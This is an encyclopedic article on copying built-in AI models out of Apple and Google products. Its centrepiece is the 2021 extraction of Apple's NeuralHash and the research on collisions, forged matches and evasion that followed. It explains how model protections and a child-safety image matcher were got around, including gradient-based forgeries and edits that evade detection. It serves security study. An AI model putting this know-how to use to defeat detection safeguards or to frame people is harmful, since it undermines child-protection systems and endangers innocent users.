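# Extraction of built-in AI models from consumer operating systems and browsers

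## How built-in models reach a device, and what counts as extracting one

Built-in AI models are machine-learning models that come with an operating system or web browser and run on the user's own phone or computer. Apple, Google and Microsoft ship them for jobs such as filtering spam, transcribing speech, matching photographs and summarizing text. Extraction means copying such a model out of the product in a form that someone can read or run elsewhere. Hobbyists and researchers did this repeatedly between 2021 and 2026, copying NeuralHash, Apple's image-matching model, and Gemini Nano, the language model in Google's Chrome browser. They also read the written instructions that steer Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features.

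*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a study of Android apps, lists several practical reasons for vendors to run models locally: the features work without a network connection, private data seldom leaves the device, and the developer needs less server capacity. The drawback for the vendor is that the model sits on hardware belonging to strangers. The device must hold everything needed to produce the model's answers, whereas a cloud service shows users only the answers.

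### Weights, quantization and adapters

A trained model has a structure and a set of weights. The structure specifies which operations run, in what order, and on arrays of what size. The weights are the numbers in those arrays, adjusted during training until the outputs are good. Anyone who has both can run the model, though a language model also needs its tokenizer, the table that turns text into the numbered units the model works on.

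Weights make up nearly all of a large model's file, so its size is easy to estimate:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Apple says AFM 3 Core, its standard on-device language model of 2026, has 3 billion parameters, which here means weights. At 16 bits each, they would fill 3 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 6 billion bytes, or 6 GB. At 4 bits each, they would fill 1.5 GB. Storing weights with fewer bits is called quantization. It reduces accuracy somewhat, because 4 bits can represent only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. Apple reduces the loss by letting the model adapt to the rounding during training.

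Quantizing a model does not conceal its contents. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, a survey of the models inside Apple's operating systems, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) found the 8-bit and 16-bit files as easy to interpret as the full 32-bit ones.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specializes a base model for one task. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Suppose the base model contains a matrix W with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, about 4.2 million weights. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, one of 2,048 × 16 and one of 16 × 2,048. The adapter stores only 65,536 numbers for that matrix, 1.6% of the original. A vendor can therefore ship one large base model with many small adapters, such as one for proofreading and another for summaries. An adapter is of little use on its own because its numbers are corrections to the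 weights of one particular base model.

### Three routes onto the device

Many of Apple's models arrive inside the operating system image, on the part of the disk reserved for the system, and change only when the system is updated. Apple publishes these images as downloadable firmware files, so a researcher can search one without owning the device. Agyemang and colleagues took models from images for the iPhone, iPad, Apple TV and Mac. One image was of iOS 12, which was first released in 2018.

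Other Apple models come as separate assets. Agyemang and colleagues describe two delivery mechanisms. TrialAssets delivers variants of a model independently of the system image so that Apple can compare them, and MobileAsset downloads files on demand and keeps them outside the system volume. Much of Apple Intelligence reaches the Mac as MobileAsset files, packaged as sealed disk images that Apple calls cryptexes. The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* (2025) reports that a Mac running macOS 15.5 loaded 23 of them at startup, totaling 7.2 GB. The company's *Which cryptexes does macOS Tahoe load?* (2026) reports that the number had risen to 28 by macOS 26.2, including one that stores security certificates. An outsider can learn a good deal from their file names. One image holds a base language model marked "3B", and others are named after features such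 as mail replies, proofreading and summarization.

Chrome delivers Gemini Nano as a browser component, which it updates separately from the main program. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes the process. The download usually begins when a website first calls a browser function that depends on Gemini Nano. Chrome runs a short graphics test to estimate the machine's speed, then downloads a larger or smaller variant (about 4 billion or 2 billion parameters, for example). Computers that fail the test may still run the model on the main processor if they meet other requirements; the rest get no model. If a function needs an adapter, Chrome downloads that too.

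The model file is easy to find. 9to5Google (2026) traced about 4 GB of disk space to a file called weights.bin in one of Chrome's folders. The file may not stay there long, because Chrome checks for a new base model each time it starts, and every update replaces the whole model. Google says that a new base version always requires new adapters. Chrome also deletes the model when free disk space runs low. Anyone who wants a particular version of Gemini Nano has to copy it while it is there, whereas old iPhone firmware can remain available for years.

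### What the protections do

File permissions are an operating system's rules for which users and programs may open which files. To reach Apple's model files on an iPhone itself, a researcher generally needs a jailbreak, which removes Apple's restrictions on the device. A Mac is more open, and Agyemang and colleagues listed 361 compiled models in the system folder of a local Mac. Permissions protect users well from each other and from malicious apps, but they do little to protect a vendor from a computer's owner, who can usually act as its administrator. They also don't apply to a firmware image that someone has downloaded and opened on another machine.

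The sealed system volume is the read-only, signed part of an Apple device's storage that holds the operating system. Apple (2026) explains the mechanism in *Apple Platform Security*. The system computes hashes, or short fingerprints, of the data on the volume. It then hashes those hashes, up through a tree, until a single value at the top depends on every byte below. Apple signs this value, which is called the seal. At startup, the device checks the seal and stops if it does not match. Later, whenever a program reads system data, the device checks the hash again and withholds any data that has changed.

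All of this guards against alteration. A program that copies a model file leaves the original unchanged, so the hashes still match. Apple says that since macOS 11 the system volume "no longer needs to be encrypted", because the seal already detects tampering. Agyemang and colleagues also distinguish between reading and altering models in their analysis of attackers. Someone with full administrative control of an otherwise unmodified iPhone can read every model on it but cannot rewrite the ones on the sealed volume. The cryptexes work in a similar way, with macOS checking each seal before it mounts the image.

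In 2024, with iOS 18, Apple began to wrap the disk images in its firmware files in an encrypted container. This adds a step to reading the firmware but keeps nobody from it as long as Apple hands out the keys, which it could in principle stop doing. Levin (2024), in *‘tis the Season*, found that the new format's header includes an address at Apple for obtaining the key. He could not see why Apple had gone back to encrypting the images, given how little an earlier scheme, used up to iOS 9, had achieved. ipsw's *AEA*, a documentation page for a widely used open-source firmware tool, describes the keys as coming from a public Apple server, apparently one per release for iOS and another for macOS. Agyemang and colleagues used the same tool in 2026 to open images of iOS 26.

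A vendor can also encrypt the model file and keep the key under tighter control. Apple has offered this to app developers since 2020 for Core ML, its software for running models on its devices. According to Apple's *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020), the file stays encrypted in transit and on disk, the device fetches the key from Apple when the app first loads the model, and the decrypted model exists only in memory. Apple's current documentation still includes the option (*Encrypting a Model in Your App*). Apple has not applied it throughout its own products. Agyemang and colleagues found hundreds of built-in model files with readable weights.

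A processor cannot calculate with weights that are still encrypted in this way, so the key and the decrypted weights must both be on the device at some point. In a study of 46,753 Android apps, Sun and colleagues found 1,468 that ran models locally, of which 602 (41%) stored the models unencrypted. They ran the others, let each app decrypt its own model, and searched the memory for the decrypted model. They report recovering models from 66% of the apps that used protection. Because developers often license the same face-recognition or card-reading software, 18 distinct models recovered this way were used in 347 apps.

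Those figures are six years old and concern third-party apps, so they are weak evidence of how well Google or Apple protects a model today. But the underlying weakness remains, and *TZ-LLM* (2025) proposes to address it by running language models inside Arm TrustZone, an area of the processor that the hardware isolates from the main operating system. The isolation takes extra time and memory, so some designs keep only part of the model inside such an area and disguise the weights they leave outside. However, *SoK* (2026), an overview of attacks on mobile AI systems, describes a method called ArrowMatch that recovers the private weights by comparing the disguised ones with those of a public model.

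Undocumented formats are the last obstacle, and often the one that takes the most work. Developers usually start from a documented Core ML file, but Apple installs a compiled version, which is a folder of files with no published specification and no public tool to reverse the compilation. Apple's own desktop software for Core ML cannot load these folders because they lack an index file that the device doesn't need. Agyemang and colleagues wrote a converter that recovers the program and weights, rewrites them in the documented format, and tests each result by loading it and running a prediction. They examined 855 compiled models and made 155 of them loadable. The weights were mostly stored as plain numbers after a short header. Working out an unfamiliar format takes skill and time, but one person can do it once and publish a tool for others to use.

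### Four things people call extraction

In its loosest sense, "extraction" includes calling a model in place, which means feeding it chosen inputs inside the vendor's software and collecting the outputs without copying the weights. Pastuszak (2026) describes doing this in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*. He tried to decrypt an app's encrypted Core ML model but failed because FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles the key in heavily obfuscated code. He then attached a debugger to the running app and called the prediction function directly with his own inputs. This let him use the model without obtaining a copy, but he still needed the app and Apple's software to run it.

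Others read a model's instructions or rules. System instructions are text that the vendor places before the user's input to tell a language model how to behave. Safety rules are lists of words and patterns that the product uses to block or change inputs and outputs. Reading either can reveal what a vendor worries about, but it doesn't let the reader run the model.

Extraction in the strict sense begins with copying the weights. The copy may not run at first, but its holder can still study it, for example by counting its layers or checking whether two products contain the same model. Agyemang and colleagues made such a comparison and found that all 22 uncompiled models in an iPad image were byte-for-byte identical to those in the iPhone image.

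Converting the weights to run elsewhere is a further step, and it may succeed only partly. The converted models in Agyemang and colleagues' survey load and make predictions on desktop software, but the researchers assume that the models behave the same way there as on a phone. Apple's US English filter for text messages takes a large array of numbers as input. The component that turns a message into that array was not in any of the files the researchers recovered, so they had to build a substitute. They ran Apple's own network, but its results with the substitute may differ from those on a phone.

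Academic papers often use "model extraction" to mean sending a model many queries and training a new model to imitate its answers, rather than copying its weights. *THEMIS* (2025) notes that most research on extraction concerns cloud models, which outsiders can reach only through such queries or through indirect signals, and that extraction from devices has received much less study. An imitation has its own weights and perhaps a different structure, and its training data and its maker's computing budget limit how closely it matches the original. A copy of the weights gives the same answers as the original, even on inputs that nobody has tried. Its holder can also calculate exactly how a small change to an input would change the output, which makes it much easier to construct inputs that fool the model.

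### Two clocks

Time to extraction is the gap between a model's arrival on devices and its first public extraction. It can also be measured from the date the public learns that the model exists. The two figures can differ widely because a vendor may install a model months before announcing the feature that uses it. If a model is on devices for eight months before the announcement and is extracted within a week after it, the time to extraction is about eight months by the first measure and at most a week by the second.

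The second clock is usually the better measure of difficulty, because few people look for a model they have never heard of. It still partly measures interest, since an obscure keyboard model may go uncopied for years because nobody wants it. Both clocks stop only at a public extraction, and a competitor or an intelligence service that copied the files earlier would have had no reason to disclose it. The figures are therefore upper limits on how long a model stayed uncopied.

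## Apple's NeuralHash, taken from iOS and macOS in 2021

On 5 August 2021, Apple announced that its devices would check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse (New America, *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes*). Under the plan, described in Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), an iPhone or iPad would run a model called NeuralHash on a photograph before storing it in iCloud, Apple's online storage service. NeuralHash computes a perceptual hash, a short code that is the same or nearly the same for similar images. The device would then compare this code with a list of hashes of known abuse images. The list would come from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US nonprofit, and other child-safety organizations.

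Cryptography would prevent the phone's owner from reading the list or learning whether a photograph had matched. Apple could read the results only after an account passed a threshold number of matches, initially 30, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). Apple's staff would then review the matches and, if they were real, disable the account and report it to the National Center.

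Apple argued that matching on the device was better for privacy than scanning photographs in the cloud. On-device matching also required a copy of the hashing model on every participating phone. Apple said the feature would arrive later that year in updates to iOS 15 and its other new systems, but the model was already on phones running iOS 14.3, which Apple had released the previous December.

### Finding the model under a disguised name

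A developer calling himself Asuhariet Ygvar, apparently a pseudonym according to the blog Educated Guesswork, found it there. He announced the find in a Reddit post, which iHorseHead reproduced in *AppleNeuralHash2ONNX*, a thread on the MacRumors forum. Ygvar wrote that the algorithm existed "as early as iOS 14.3", under obfuscated class names. Classes are units of program code, usually named for what they do. He got past the obfuscation by reverse engineering some private functions, which Apple's own programs use but Apple does not document for other developers.

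*AppleNeuralHash2ONNX* (AsuharietYgvar, 2021) credits *nhcalc*, a small open-source program for macOS 11.3 or later, with uncovering the private functions. *nhcalc* passes a picture to Vision, the image-analysis library in macOS and iOS, and prints the NeuralHash that Vision returns. It runs the model where it is installed, whereas AsuharietYgvar copied the model itself.

9to5Mac's *Developer claims to have reverse-engineered Apple's CSAM detection* reports the reasons Ygvar gave when a Reddit commenter asked how he could be sure that he had found NeuralHash. Although the classes had been disguised, the names of the model files still began with "NeuralHashv3b-". The steps he had found also fit a technical summary published by Apple. According to the summary, NeuralHash describes an image with N floating-point numbers (the format in which computers hold fractions) and then reduces them to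 M bits, far fewer than the N numbers occupy. In Ygvar's files, N was 128 and M was 96, which fits because 128 numbers occupy 4,096 bits at 32 bits each. He added that resizing or compressing an image hardly changed its hash, which also agreed with Apple's document.

The file name is the strongest of this evidence. Many similar systems would have fit Apple's summary, which used letters instead of numbers for the dimensions, and any competent perceptual hash tolerates resizing. Apple removed most of the remaining doubt by replying that this was not the final version (MacRumors, *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*, 2021). According to Educated Guesswork, the only really surprising part of the affair was that a version of NeuralHash was already on Apple's devices.

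### Four files and a converter

The copy required four files from macOS or iOS:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| NeuralHashv3b-current.espresso.net | The network's structure |
| NeuralHashv3b-current.espresso.shape | The sizes of the arrays that pass through it |
| NeuralHashv3b-current.espresso.weights | The weights |
| neuralhash_128x96_seed1.dat | A fixed matrix that turns the network's output into a hash |

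All four files were in Vision's system folder. A Mac user could copy them directly, but copying them from an iPhone required a jailbreak. The same files were also in the firmware images that Apple offered for download, which were not encrypted in 2021, so anyone with an ordinary Linux computer could extract them. A contributor to Wolfram Community, a forum for users of Wolfram's mathematical software, posted a reconstruction of NeuralHash and gave the same location for the weights on "all up-to-date Apple computers".

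The files were in Core ML's compiled form. At the time, the structure and shape files in this form normally contained JSON, a readable text format. For NeuralHash, Apple had also compressed these two files with LZFSE, which free software can decompress without a key. The weights file needed no decoding before conversion.

Ygvar then converted the model to ONNX, an open file format for neural networks that works on most operating systems. He used his own copy of an existing script for converting compiled Core ML models to ONNX, which came from TNN, an open-source project by the Chinese company Tencent. He rebuilt the remaining steps, from preparing the image to printing the hash, in a short Python program. Anyone could now compute a NeuralHash on a Linux machine without Apple's hardware or software.

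He published the instructions and the Python program on GitHub but left out the converted model. He wrote only that he withheld it "for obvious reasons" and that readers could easily export one themselves. The reason was presumably copyright, since the weights were Apple's. The repository's size supports his claim that he left out the model. It was 14.6 KB, and the matrix alone, at 32 bits per number, would fill 96 × 128 × 4 = 49,152 bytes.

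This made little practical difference, because other people could follow the instructions. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, took the network and matrix from a Mac running macOS 11.6 and rebuilt the network in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Years later, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, took the files from an iPhone with firmware 16.2 and converted them with Ygvar's tool. They also report that Macs have had an apparently new version of NeuralHash since early 2024, and that Apple has not explained it.

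### From photograph to 96 bits

Apple's summary had already outlined the algorithm. On 9 August, The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021) explained that training used pairs of images and that the final step produced one bit for each of a set of measurements. The four files supplied the numbers that outsiders lacked.

NeuralHash starts by converting the photograph to red, green and blue values and resizing it to 360 × 360 pixels, whatever its original proportions. It then rescales the color values from their usual range of 0 to 255 to a range of −1 to 1. This leaves 360 × 360 × 3 = 388,800 numbers.

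These go into a neural network that Struppek and colleagues identify as a modified MobileNetV3, from a family of compact image networks designed for phones. Its 1.8 million weights would take up 7.2 MB at 32 bits each, so any laptop can run it. Its output is a vector, or ordered list, of 128 numbers that have no obvious meaning individually. Apple used contrastive training, in which the network is given pairs of images, each containing an image and either an altered version of it or a different image. Training adjusts the weights until an image and its altered versions produce vectors pointing in nearly the same direction, while different images produce vectors pointing in different directions.

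The last stage turns the 128 numbers into 96 bits with the matrix from the fourth file. The matrix has 96 rows of 128 numbers. For each row, the program multiplies the row's numbers by the corresponding numbers in the vector and adds up the products. Writing z for the vector and rᵢ for row i:

sᵢ = rᵢ₁z₁ + rᵢ₂z₂ + … + rᵢ,₁₂₈z₁₂₈

Bit i of the hash is 1 if the sum sᵢ is positive and 0 if it is negative.

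The matrix dimensions are consistent throughout the repository, although their order varies. The file name gives them as 128x96, while Ygvar's list of steps gives them as 96x128, the order needed to multiply a vector of 128 numbers. His sample hash, ab14febaa837b6c1484c35e6, has 24 hexadecimal digits of 4 bits each, for a total of 96 bits. *nhcalc*, which gets the hash from Apple's own code, prints 16 characters that each encode 6 bits, which is also 96 bits.

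### A worked example with four bits

Suppose the network produced only three numbers and the matrix had only four rows. A photograph gives the vector (0.5, −1, 2). For the first row, (1, 0, 1), the sum is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 2.5, which is positive, so the first bit is 1. The table shows this calculation for all four rows, both for the original photograph and for a slightly edited copy whose vector is (0.6, −0.9, 2.1).

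| Row of the matrix | Sum, original | Bit | Sum, edited copy | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 2.5 | 1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| (2, 1, −1) | −2.0 | 0 | −1.8 | 0 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0.2) | −0.1 | 0 | 0.12 | 1 |

The original's hash is 1010 and the edited copy's is 1011. All four sums changed slightly, but only the fourth was close enough to zero to change sign. An unrelated photograph with the vector (−1, 2, 0.5) would get 0011, which differs from the original's hash in two of the four bits. Doubling every number in the original vector would double the sums but leave their signs the same, so the hash depends only on the vector's direction.

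Geometrically, each row defines a flat surface through the origin, and the bit records which side of the surface the vector is on. In the toy example, these surfaces are planes in three dimensions. Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, describe the real matrix as 96 random hyperplanes, the equivalent surfaces in 128 dimensions. The word "seed" in the matrix's file name also suggests that the matrix was randomly generated, since a seed is the starting value for a random-number generator.

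Random surfaces make the number of differing bits a measure of the angle between two vectors. Picture the vectors as two arrows from the same point, θ degrees apart. A surface in a random direction cuts the plane containing both arrows along a line. That line is equally likely to lie at any angle from 0 to 180 degrees, and it separates the arrows if it falls in the gap between them, which happens with probability θ/180. With 96 surfaces:

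expected number of differing bits = 96 × θ ÷ 180

Vectors 10 degrees apart should therefore differ in about 5 bits, and vectors at right angles should differ in 48, or half the bits. Requiring an exact match is strict, because even vectors 1 degree apart have only a (1 − 1/180)⁹⁶, or about 59%, chance of agreeing in all 96 bits.

### Why the copy and a phone can disagree

Ygvar warned that, because of rounding, his program's hash might differ by a few bits from the one an iOS device would produce for the same picture. A floating-point number has a fixed number of digits, so the computer rounds after each operation, and the result can depend on the order of the operations. With three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different chips order their sums differently and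 may carry different numbers of digits. According to Ygvar, NeuralHash has more than 200 layers, or successive stages of calculation, and the errors build up from one to the next. They can eventually change the sign of a sum very near zero, like the fourth one in the toy example.

His repository lists the hashes that four setups produced for a single picture. The converted model's hash differed from that of a Mac with Apple's M1 chip in 2 of the 96 bits. An iPad Pro's hash differed from the Mac's in 9 bits and from the converted model's in 7, so the copy matched the Mac more closely than the iPad did. A single picture is thin evidence, and rounding may not account for all nine bits. Differences in how each device decodes or resizes the picture could also contribute.

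Struppek and colleagues tested the copying process much more thoroughly. They hashed 100,000 images with their own PyTorch version and with a separately extracted ONNX model, and the results differed in one bit of one hash. The two versions were made with different conversion processes, so probably neither process corrupted the network. The researchers did not compare either version with a phone, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much results vary among Apple's own devices.

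The disagreement between devices would have mattered for Apple's plan. Ygvar thought it highly likely that Apple would accept matches that were off by a few bits. Educated Guesswork understood the system to need exact matches, and said Apple could either make its devices give consistent results or put every likely variant of a hash on the list. The blog considered this a minor operational problem.

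### Early tests of what the hash tolerates

*Expanded Protections for Children* says that an image keeps the same hash after slight cropping, resizing or conversion to black and white. But in his first tests, Ygvar found that the hash could withstand resizing and compression "but not cropping or rotations". The page for *nhcalc* reports similar results from Apple's own code. An image kept its hash even when reduced to below 200 × 100 pixels, but cropping or rotating it changed the hash. Neither source gives the number of images tested or the amount of cropping, so these tests do not rule out that the hash would survive a very slight crop.

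Struppek and colleagues later systematically measured how altering an image changes its hash, using 1,281,167 images from ImageNet, a standard research collection of labeled photographs. Rotating an image by one degree changed more than 5% of the hash's 96 bits on average, and rotating it by 32 degrees changed more than 30%. Two unrelated images would be expected to differ in about half their bits. Shifting an image by 32 pixels both horizontally and vertically changed about 11%. Cropping changed steadily more bits as more of the picture was removed. JPEG compression that still left reasonable image quality changed only about 2%.

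When they shrank a picture, the hash changed almost in proportion to the reduction. But they kept the frame at its original size in all their experiments and filled any empty space with black, so they apparently measured the effect of a smaller picture inside a black border. This does not necessarily contradict the early testers' results, because those testers resized the whole image. That should change the hash little, since NeuralHash begins by scaling every image to 360 × 360.

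Struppek and colleagues suspect that the altered images in Apple's training pairs differed mainly in color. That would explain why changing an image's color saturation altered only 1% to 2% of the hash bits, while rotating it had a much larger effect. Apple has not published its training details, so this remains a guess.

### The dates

Apple (2020) issued its security notice for iOS 14.3 on 14 December 2020, the day of the release. The public learned of NeuralHash on 5 August 2021. Ygvar created his repository on 15 August, according to GitHub's records, but the news came out on 18 August. MacRumors dates his announcement to that morning, and a Motherboard report quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) gives the same day. By 09:15 UTC, commenters in the Hacker News thread *Convert Apple NeuralHash model for CSAM Detection to ONNX* (2021) were quoting from the repository.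 Within hours another user had produced a collision, two different images with the same hash.

Extraction came 247 days after the model arrived on devices and 13 days after Apple's announcement. Ygvar created the repository ten days after the announcement.

The longer figure, 247 days, depends on Ygvar's statement that the model was in iOS 14.3. His published instructions cover only iOS 14.7 and macOS 11.4 onward, and he does not say whether he searched any version before 14.3. If the model was also in an earlier version, it went uncopied for longer than that.

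## What people did with the extracted NeuralHash, and Apple's response

The Verge, in a report quoted by OSNews, identified Cory Cornelius as the person who produced a NeuralHash collision within hours of the news about Ygvar's converter. His two images were a photograph of a dog and a gray, computer-generated pattern that looked nothing like one.

Someone had made the pattern to match the dog's hash. Cryptographers call such an image a second preimage, and it is generally harder to find than a collision between any two images. In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), fourteen security researchers, including Bruce Schneier and Ronald Rivest, reported that anonymous people made several second preimages within 48 hours of the code's publication. The forgeries soon became less conspicuous. By 8 September, a website quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* was showing pictures of kittens that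 all had the hash of a photograph of a dog.

### How the weights helped

A 96-bit hash can take 2⁹⁶ values, or about 8 × 10²⁸. If NeuralHash's bits were random and independent, someone hashing a million random images per second would need about 2.5 quadrillion years to match one chosen value. Finding any two images with the same hash would take about 2⁴⁸ attempts, or about nine years at the same speed, because each new image can match any of the earlier ones.

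This kind of trial and error treats the model as a black box, using only the images that go in and the hashes that come out. *nhcalc* already gave Mac owners such access. An attacker learns little about their progress from a hash, because it records only the signs of NeuralHash's 96 final sums. If an edit to the picture raises one sum from −2.0 to −0.1, the bit is still 0, and the attacker can't tell that it nearly changed.

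Someone with the weights can see the sums themselves and use calculus to work out how fast each sum would rise or fall as each of the 388,800 numbers describing the picture changes. A computer can use these rates, called gradients, to find tiny changes across the whole picture that would together move its hash toward the target. It can then improve the forgery step by step instead of guessing.

*What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a post on internet security engineer Eric Rescorla's blog Educated Guesswork, explains why perceptual hashes lend themselves to this. Designers want similar images to have similar hashes, so there is usually a gradual path from one hash to another. Rescorla was not sure that anyone could design a perceptual hash without this feature.

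An attacker can do some of this without the weights. Bhatia and Meng found that NeuralHash is approximately linear, so combining two images roughly combines their sums. They used this to evade matching and to produce near-collisions. But they first had to discover this peculiarity of NeuralHash, whereas the gradient method is standard and works on neural networks in general.

### Collisions among ordinary photographs

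Brad Dwyer, a co-founder of the computer-vision company Roboflow, wanted to know how often unaltered photographs match by chance. *ImageNet contains naturally occurring NeuralHash collisions* (Roboflow, 2021), published on 19 August, describes his search through 1,431,168 pictures from ImageNet. The search required a model that he could run on a large collection, but no gradients.

After Dwyer set aside 8,272 files that were exact duplicates of others, 595 collisions remained. Most were between versions of the same picture that differed in size, color, compression or watermark. NeuralHash is supposed to match such versions. Only two pairs showed different things: a nail and a snow ski, and a hatchet and a nematode worm.

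He gave the rate as 2 in 2 trillion comparisons, but he got that total by squaring the number of images, which counts every pair twice. There were about 1.02 trillion distinct pairs, so roughly one in 500 billion collided. That is rare, but if the 96-bit codes were truly random, the chance of even one collision among that many pairs would be about 1 in 77 quadrillion. All four pictures had solid-colored backgrounds, so plain pictures may be more prone to collide.

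Dwyer compared his result with Apple's own test. In its *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*, Apple (2021) reported 3 false matches when it compared 100 million photographs with hashes from the National Center's collection. It found none in a separate test of about 500,000 pornographic images of adults. Dwyer thought Apple's figure plausible, but the comparison depends on the number of hashes in the collection, which he could not find. The two rates per distinct pair agree if the collection held about 15,000 hashes, but if it held a million, the ImageNet rate was about 65 times Apple's. Dwyer's two collisions are also too few to measure a rate precisely.

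Photographs of faces collide much more often. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities, with and without different kinds of blurring, and the same number of pictures without people. They repeated the experiment with the newer version from Macs. The table gives the number of collisions between pictures that looked different.

| Set of 202,599 pictures | Version from iOS 16.2 | Newer Mac version |
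|---|---|---|
| No people | 0 | 0 |
| Faces, unblurred | 12 | 12 |
| Faces, light blur | 12 | 50 |
| Blur on the face only | 6 | 90 |
| Faces, medium blur | 126 | more than 500 |
| Faces, heavy blur | 270 | more than 1,000 |

With the older version of NeuralHash, the first collision between unblurred faces came after about 70,000 hashes, compared with the 2⁴⁸, or 281 trillion, expected of a random 96-bit code. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this to bits that carry less information than they should. Each bit was 1 about half the time for pictures without people, but for faces, 30 of the 96 bits were 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time, and many bits were correlated. On unblurred faces, NeuralHash produced about as many collisions as a random 31-bit code would. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results.

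Their figures can't be used directly to estimate false accusations under Apple's plan. About one pair of celebrity photographs in 1.7 billion collided, some 300 times the ImageNet rate. If Apple's 100 million test photographs had matched the National Center's hashes at that rate, a list of only about 50 hashes would have produced the 3 false matches. The real list was surely much longer, so Apple's photographs matched it far less often than the portraits matched one another. One likely reason is that the portraits are mostly frontal and similarly composed. The researchers acknowledge that the collection is narrow and that they had no abuse images to test. As far as they knew, though, nobody outside Apple had confirmed Apple's figures either.

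They also checked how often NeuralHash failed to match similar pictures. The celebrity collection contains at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates, and NeuralHash missed about two thirds of them. Some of these were separate photographs of one person in a very similar pose, which Apple's system did not need to match, so the two-thirds figure overstates how often it would have missed a copy of a known picture.

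### Forced matches and evasion

Struppek and colleagues studied four kinds of deliberate attack, using the network they had rebuilt in PyTorch, which can calculate gradients automatically. In the first, an attacker alters a picture so that its hash equals one already on the list. In the second and third, the attacker tries to avoid a match, either with changes calculated from gradients or with ordinary edits such as rotation. In the fourth, someone who has only a picture's hash tries to infer what the picture shows.

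Struppek and colleagues forced matches with only minor visible changes to the pictures, so a forgery did not have to look like Cornelius's gray pattern. Framing someone under Apple's plan would have required the victim's device to upload the forgery to iCloud, and an innocent person would be more likely to keep a normal-looking photograph than a strange one. They also published a working implementation.

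Evading a match is easier than forcing one. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Schneier and his co-authors describe NeuralHash as requiring exact equality, so changing one of the hash's 96 bits is enough to hide a picture, whereas forging a match requires getting all 96 right. Struppek and colleagues found that rotating an image by one degree changed about five bits on average, which suggests that a simple photo editor would often be enough to evade a match. Gradients can be used to evade a match with changes that are harder to see.

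The extracted model also let people test edits meant to avoid detection. Apple's design hid matches from the phone's owner, but anyone with the model could hash a picture before and after editing it and see whether the hash had changed.

The experiments on inferring a picture's content from its hash were less successful. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report a best result of 52% for some categories of image. A hash therefore leaks some information about a photograph, but far too little to reconstruct it.

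### Whether a collision threatened Apple's system

On the day of the news, Apple told Motherboard that people had tested a generic version of NeuralHash, not the final one it would use for iCloud Photos, according to MacRumors. Matthew Green, who teaches cryptography at Johns Hopkins University, acknowledged that Apple might change the function before launch. But he expected that if collisions existed in this version, "they'll exist in the system Apple eventually activates".

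Apple dropped the plan before activating any version, so nobody can test this directly. The indirect evidence favors Green. Rescorla's explanation of why forgery works applies to perceptual hashes generally, and a retrained network would still have had gradients. The two later versions that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested also had collisions between faces, but these were accidental, and the researchers did not try to forge images for the newest version.

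Apple also told Motherboard that it had made the algorithm public so that researchers could verify it. This was true only in a limited sense, because Apple had put NeuralHash into an operating system that anyone could inspect, but under disguised names and without publishing the weights. Before the extraction, Rescorla had pointed out on Educated Guesswork that an attacker might get the algorithm by reverse engineering Apple's software, and that Apple's promise of verifiability depended on outsiders being able to do so. Keeping the algorithm secret would have made evasion harder but undermined that promise. If the version on phones was not final, nobody could yet verify the final version.

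Apple's more substantial defense was that a NeuralHash match alone would do nothing to an account. Several other safeguards stood behind it.

**The threshold.** The protection that the 30-match threshold gives against accidents is easy to estimate. Suppose that an innocent photograph has a chance p of matching the list and that an account holds M photographs. The expected number of false matches is λ = p × M. If the matches are independent and λ is small, then:

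chance of at least 30 false matches ≈ λ³⁰ × e^(−λ) ÷ 30!

Here e is about 2.718, and 30! means 30 × 29 × … × 1. To be cautious, Apple assumed that p was one in a million, about 33 times the rate it had measured. For an account with a million photographs, this makes λ equal to 1 and the chance about 1.4 × 10⁻³³. The chance reaches Apple's stated limit of one in a trillion only when the account has nearly 6 million photographs.

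The formula fails if false matches come in clusters. Sarah Jamie Lewis, a privacy researcher quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision*, gave the example of burst shots, which are nearly identical frames taken in a second or two. If one matched by chance, several others might too. The formula also doesn't apply to a deliberate attack, because a forger who can make one matching image can make 30.

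Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would check small copies of the matching pictures with a second perceptual hash, which Apple kept private. Apple said it chose this hash to catch images altered to fool NeuralHash. In *More on Apple’s iPhone Backdoor* (Schneier on Security, 2021), Schneier doubted that the second check was part of the original design, because the original specification did not discuss it.

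The dates only partly support him. Rescorla agrees that Apple did not mention the second hash at first. But Apple described it in the threat model review. According to MacRumors, Apple released that review on 13 August, five days before the collision, so it did not invent the second hash in response to Cornelius. Apple may have added the hash after the first wave of criticism, or just left it out of the first documents.

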